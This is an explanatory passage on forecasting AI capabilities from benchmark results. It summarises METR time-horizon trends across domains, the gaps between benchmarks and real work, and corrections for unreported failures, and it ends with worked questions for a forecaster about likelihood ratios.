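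METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) estimates horizons from nine existing benchmarks. Where a benchmark gave only an overall score, the paper assumes that each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, as in METR's software tests. Under that assumption, a system with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 35% of two-hour tasks and 23% of four-hour tasks.

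Horizons grew at fairly similar rates in software, maths contests and science questions, doubling every two to six months and reaching 50 to 200 minutes or more. Horizons for using a computer through its screen or web pages grew at a similar rate but were 40 to 100 times shorter. Tesla's self-driving system improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months. None of the domains showed growth clearly slower than exponential. The method didn't work for questions about videos, because long videos were hardly harder for the models than short ones.

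Someone who knew only the software trend could have made a good guess at how fast computer use was improving, but would have greatly overestimated its level. A 50-fold gap is about 5.6 doublings, which take almost two years at four months each. That matches METR's estimate of how far computer use lagged behind software. At Tesla's rate, closing the same gap would take more than nine years.

The similar growth rates aren't strong evidence about architecture. Many of the same language models appear in several of these benchmarks, so one improved model can raise several curves. Self-driving was the clearest case of a separately built system, and its growth rate was the outlier. Some task lengths were also estimates, and METR warns that any single benchmark's result is noisy. Management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States, were mostly missing from the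 data.

Later measurements are consistent with the main pattern but weaken the claim that growth rates are alike. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) used a larger set of software tasks and shortened the estimated doubling time since 2023 from 165 days to 131. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (latest listed update May 2026) still describes similar exponential trends at different levels, and warns that its values above 16 hours are unreliable. But *Think Fast* (2026) tested models on a broader set of domains without letting them write out their reasoning, and found a doubling time of 373 days. Growth rates also seemed to vary between those domains, although the estimate for each was noisy.

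The measure itself is open to some doubt. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) examined 228 software tasks and found that, overall, the time people need for a task is a good guide to how hard it is for AI, but that the relationship has a kink between 2 and 30 minutes.

In November 2026, METR published new results on much longer and more open-ended tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) also warn that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, some capabilities kept growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement. METR's staff did not consider any of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models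 were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

Even within software research, measured ability can differ greatly between benchmarks and real work. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, by the technology writer Naam, compares benchmark-based estimates with figures that OpenAI and Google released about work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the real time horizons were about 16 minutes at OpenAI, after Naam adjusted for faulty tasks and tools, and nine minutes at Google. The estimates were 33 and 41 times longer, respectively. Part of the gap arises because the people who set METR's task times were new to each problem, and an expert who knows the project can be up to ten times faster. The estimates also relied partly on a general capability index, since METR hadn't measured the newest models directly. Even so, a gap this large is a good reason to use a high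 false-alarm rate when forecasting performance in a job from a benchmark result.

### Failures that nobody reported

METR also suspects that people create benchmarks for domains where they expect progress soon, which would make rapid progress look more common than it is. Published applications of an architecture have a similar bias. A simple correction shows how large the effect can be.

Suppose a forecaster finds nine reported successes and one reported failure, for an apparent success rate of 90%. If researchers report failures only a quarter as often as successes, the one reported failure represents about four actual failures. The corrected rate is 9/(9 + 4), or about 69%.

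The reporting rate is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If researchers report failures half as often as successes, the corrected success rate is 82%, but if they report failures a tenth as often, it is 47%. The best way to estimate the bias is to compare the original claims with results from researchers who tested many methods themselves, as Grinsztajn and colleagues did on tabular data.

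A record with no failures also needs correcting, but this formula can't correct it, because multiplying zero failures by four still gives zero. If the true success rate is 69% and researchers are a quarter as likely to report a failure as a success, about 90% of reports will be successes. Ten reports would then all be successes about 35% of the time.

A forecaster can use the corrected rate as a prior for a new domain that resembles the old ones, but shouldn't also update on the same nine successes, because that would count them twice.

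### Questions for a forecaster

The questions that can make later ones unnecessary come first. The numbers are again illustrative, and each forecast starts from 30% unless stated otherwise.

1. What exactly is the forecast about? A success in software may have a high ratio for a claim about how fast computer use will improve, but a ratio near 1 for a claim about how good it already is.

2. Does a proof rule out the capability for this architecture? If the proof's assumptions hold for the real system, the forecast should be close to zero. A source of the same design that appears to succeed has probably used a shortcut or handled only short inputs, so its ratio is about 1. If the target can write out intermediate steps, a limit on a single pass doesn't settle the question.

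3. Could the source have passed the test without the capability? Suppose a shortcut lets half of the sources that lack it pass anyway. The hit rate rises from 0.9 to 0.95 and the false-alarm rate from 0.6 to 0.8, so the ratio falls from 1.5 to 1.19 and the forecast is only 34%.

4. How did the success come to the forecaster's attention? If a team tried three sources independently and reported whichever one worked, the chance of at least one success is 99.9% if the target has the capability and 93.6% if it doesn't. The ratio is 1.07, and the forecast barely moves, to 31%.

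5. What do the source and target share besides an architecture? A shared objective and similar data can raise the ratio from 1.5 to 4.5. Shared pretrained weights might reduce the false-alarm rate to 0.1, which gives a ratio of 9 and a forecast of 79%, unless fine-tuning is likely to have removed the capability.

6. Has a different architecture succeeded with the source's data? If so, the data probably deserve most of the credit, and the ratio for a target with other data should move towards 1. If other designs tried and failed, as recurrent networks did in Chan's experiments, the architecture matters more. Lowering the false-alarm rate from 0.6 to 0.45 gives a ratio of 2 and a forecast of 46%.

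7. Where are the two systems most likely to differ, and can anyone check the target there? A pilot model that passes with probability 0.8 if the target will have the capability, and 0.4 if it won't, adds a ratio of 2. That would raise a forecast of 39% to 56%, provided that the source's success hadn't already made the pilot's result likely.

8. How much of this did earlier successes already show? In the common-factor model, an eleventh success under the same conditions has a ratio of almost exactly 1. A success with scarce data or no automatic way to check answers deserves a ratio of its own.
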